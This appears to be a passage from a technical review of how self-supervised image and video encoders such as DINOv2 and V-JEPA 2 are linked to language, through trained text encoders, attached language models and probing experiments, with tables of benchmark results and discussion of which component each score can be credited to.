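With enough captioned images, researchers can link an image encoder's vectors to words without using CLIP. In *DINOv2 Meets Text*, Jose, Moutakanni and colleagues (2024) froze an image encoder and trained a new text encoder to give each caption a vector close to its own image's vector and far from those of other images. The system can then classify a photograph by finding the class name whose vector is closest to the photograph's. They used the same procedure with four self-supervised encoders and trained a CLIP model from scratch for comparison.

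| Image encoder | ImageNet accuracy from class names | Correct image found for a caption |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (not frozen) | 73.0% | 38.0% |
| Masked autoencoder | 52.3% | 13.6% |
| I-JEPA | 67.7% | 20.1% |
| DINO | 71.3% | 26.5% |
| DINOv2 | 78.8% | 30.2% |

The attribution problem is much smaller here than with a picture decoder. The text encoder never receives the image, so all the information about a particular photograph comes from the frozen encoder. The text encoder contributes only a direction for each class name, much like a row of a classifier's output weight matrix. I-JEPA's 67.7% is therefore good evidence that directions for ordinary English class names exist in a representation learned without words. The differences between encoders are harder to explain, because the models also differ in size and training images.

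The full method, dino.txt, is harder to interpret because it adds two trainable layers on top of DINOv2, which can compute things that the frozen encoder did not. In a step-by-step comparison, these layers raised the score for finding the right image from 35.1% to 42.1% but left ImageNet accuracy almost unchanged (79.8% and 79.7%). So the ability to recognise classes comes from DINOv2, while the added layers account for some of the success with whole captions. The recipe is now available for DINOv3 too, according to *dinov3.seg* (2026).

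dino.txt can also label individual patches. One of its mistakes was to label a bathroom wall "shower", which Jose and colleagues take as a sign that patches carry information about their surroundings. Some mistakes come from the words themselves. The label "building" in one dataset nearly always refers to a façade, and choosing names closer to the way people write captions raised the segmentation score by 2.1 points. A low score for a word can therefore mean that it was the wrong word.

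### Asking a language model

A language model can answer questions about a video, which makes it the most flexible decoder, but it also brings the most information from its own training. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model by training a small network, the projector, to convert the encoder's vectors into inputs the language model can use. They then trained the system on captions and question-answer pairs.

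A comparison of four frozen encoders used the same language model and the same 18 million training examples to isolate the encoder's contribution. V-JEPA 2 averaged 52.3% over seven tests, and DINOv2 averaged 45.7%. Perception Encoder and SigLIP2, which were both trained with text, averaged 49.1% and 48.1%. An encoder trained without language can evidently give a language model more useful information about video than encoders trained with language.

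The comparison doesn't show how much of the 52.3% the language model could have scored without the video, since it includes neither a version without video nor one with an untrained encoder. Minimal Video Pairs, one of the seven tests, partly addresses this. The two videos in each pair have different answers and both must be right, so a model that ignores the video scores zero, and guessing separately on each video would score 25%. V-JEPA 2 scored 31.1% and DINOv2 22.4%, which is much less impressive than the average suggests.

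Scores from larger systems are even harder to attribute to the encoder. V-JEPA 2's best result on PerceptionTest, which covers memory and physics among other things, is 84.0%, but it scored 72.0% in the controlled comparison. The higher-scoring system used a different language model and nearly five times as much training data, and it was evaluated on a different portion of the test.

A language model can also fail to report what the encoder does represent. Kim, Kim and Choi (2026), in *V-JEPA-LM*, demonstrated this with 540 test items that show two versions of a clip together and ask whether one is faster, slower or the same speed. They attached V-JEPA 2.1 to a small language model, trained it on the usual captions and questions, and looked for the answer at each stage:

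| Where | Usual training | With added speed and motion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder (linear probe) | 86.7% | 86.8% |
| Input to the language model (linear probe) | 83.5% | 91.2% |
| Language model's answer | 33.7% | 92.8% |

Chance is 33.3%. After the usual training, the information about speed reached the language model, but the model answered as if it hadn't. It gave the same answer to a clip and its altered copy 89% of the time. Kim and colleagues explain that captions rarely depend on speed, so the training never required the model to use that information.

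To fix this, they added questions whose answers change when the video is altered. For example, a clip might show someone closing a rice cooker when played forwards and opening it when played backwards. The objects and the room are the same in both versions, so the question can only be answered from the motion.

The language model could in principle have learned to exploit a shortcut during this training, but two controls provide evidence against that. With SigLIP as the encoder and the same added questions, the system reached only 55.7% on these items by the end of training, compared with 98.7% with V-JEPA. Replacing each video with its middle frame repeated lowered the average over a wider set of tests to about 38%, close to chance. Together these results show that the answers depend on motion information from V-JEPA, although an untrained video encoder would be a useful further comparison.

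Kim and colleagues also removed eight directions associated with speed from the encoder's output. Accuracy on new combinations of speeds fell from 98.9% to 65.7%, while removing random directions with the same share of the signal left it at 97.2%. This is better evidence that the information is used than the probe-based steering experiments provide, because the effect appears in the system's answers. On new speed ratios, however, accuracy fell only to 91.5%, so the eight directions don't contain everything the language model uses.

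They measured how far speed has a common direction at all. If d is the change in a clip's representation when its speed changes, the consistency across clips is

κ = (length of the average d)² / average of (length of d)².

For two clips with changes of (3, 1) and (3, −1), the average change is (3, 0), so κ is 9/10. If the changes are (3, 0) and (0, 3), κ is 0.5, and it approaches zero when many clips change in unrelated directions. For speed, κ was below 0.002 in SigLIP and 0.08 to 0.17 in the two V-JEPA encoders. The changes are far more consistent in V-JEPA, but most of the change still differs from clip to clip. If the same is true of the direction of motion, it may be another reason editing a single direction had so little effect in V-JEPA 2.

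An attached language model can also supply the word directions that the Jacobian lens requires. In *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, De Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026) fix a question, such as which word best describes an object's colour, and compute a similar average Jacobian from the image vectors to the language model's internal vector. The language model's word table then gives a score for each word. With 16 example images, this method chose the right colour from four options 72.5% of the time, compared with 55.0% for an ordinary linear probe and 90.0% for the full model. It also chose correctly 51.2% of the time among 27 colours that were absent from the examples.

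De Senneville and colleagues tested vision-language models, in which the language model is part of the system they wanted to understand. A language model would have to be added to V-JEPA 2. The directions would then show what that added model uses to answer a question, but V-JEPA 2's predictor, which never receives the question, might rely on quite different ones.
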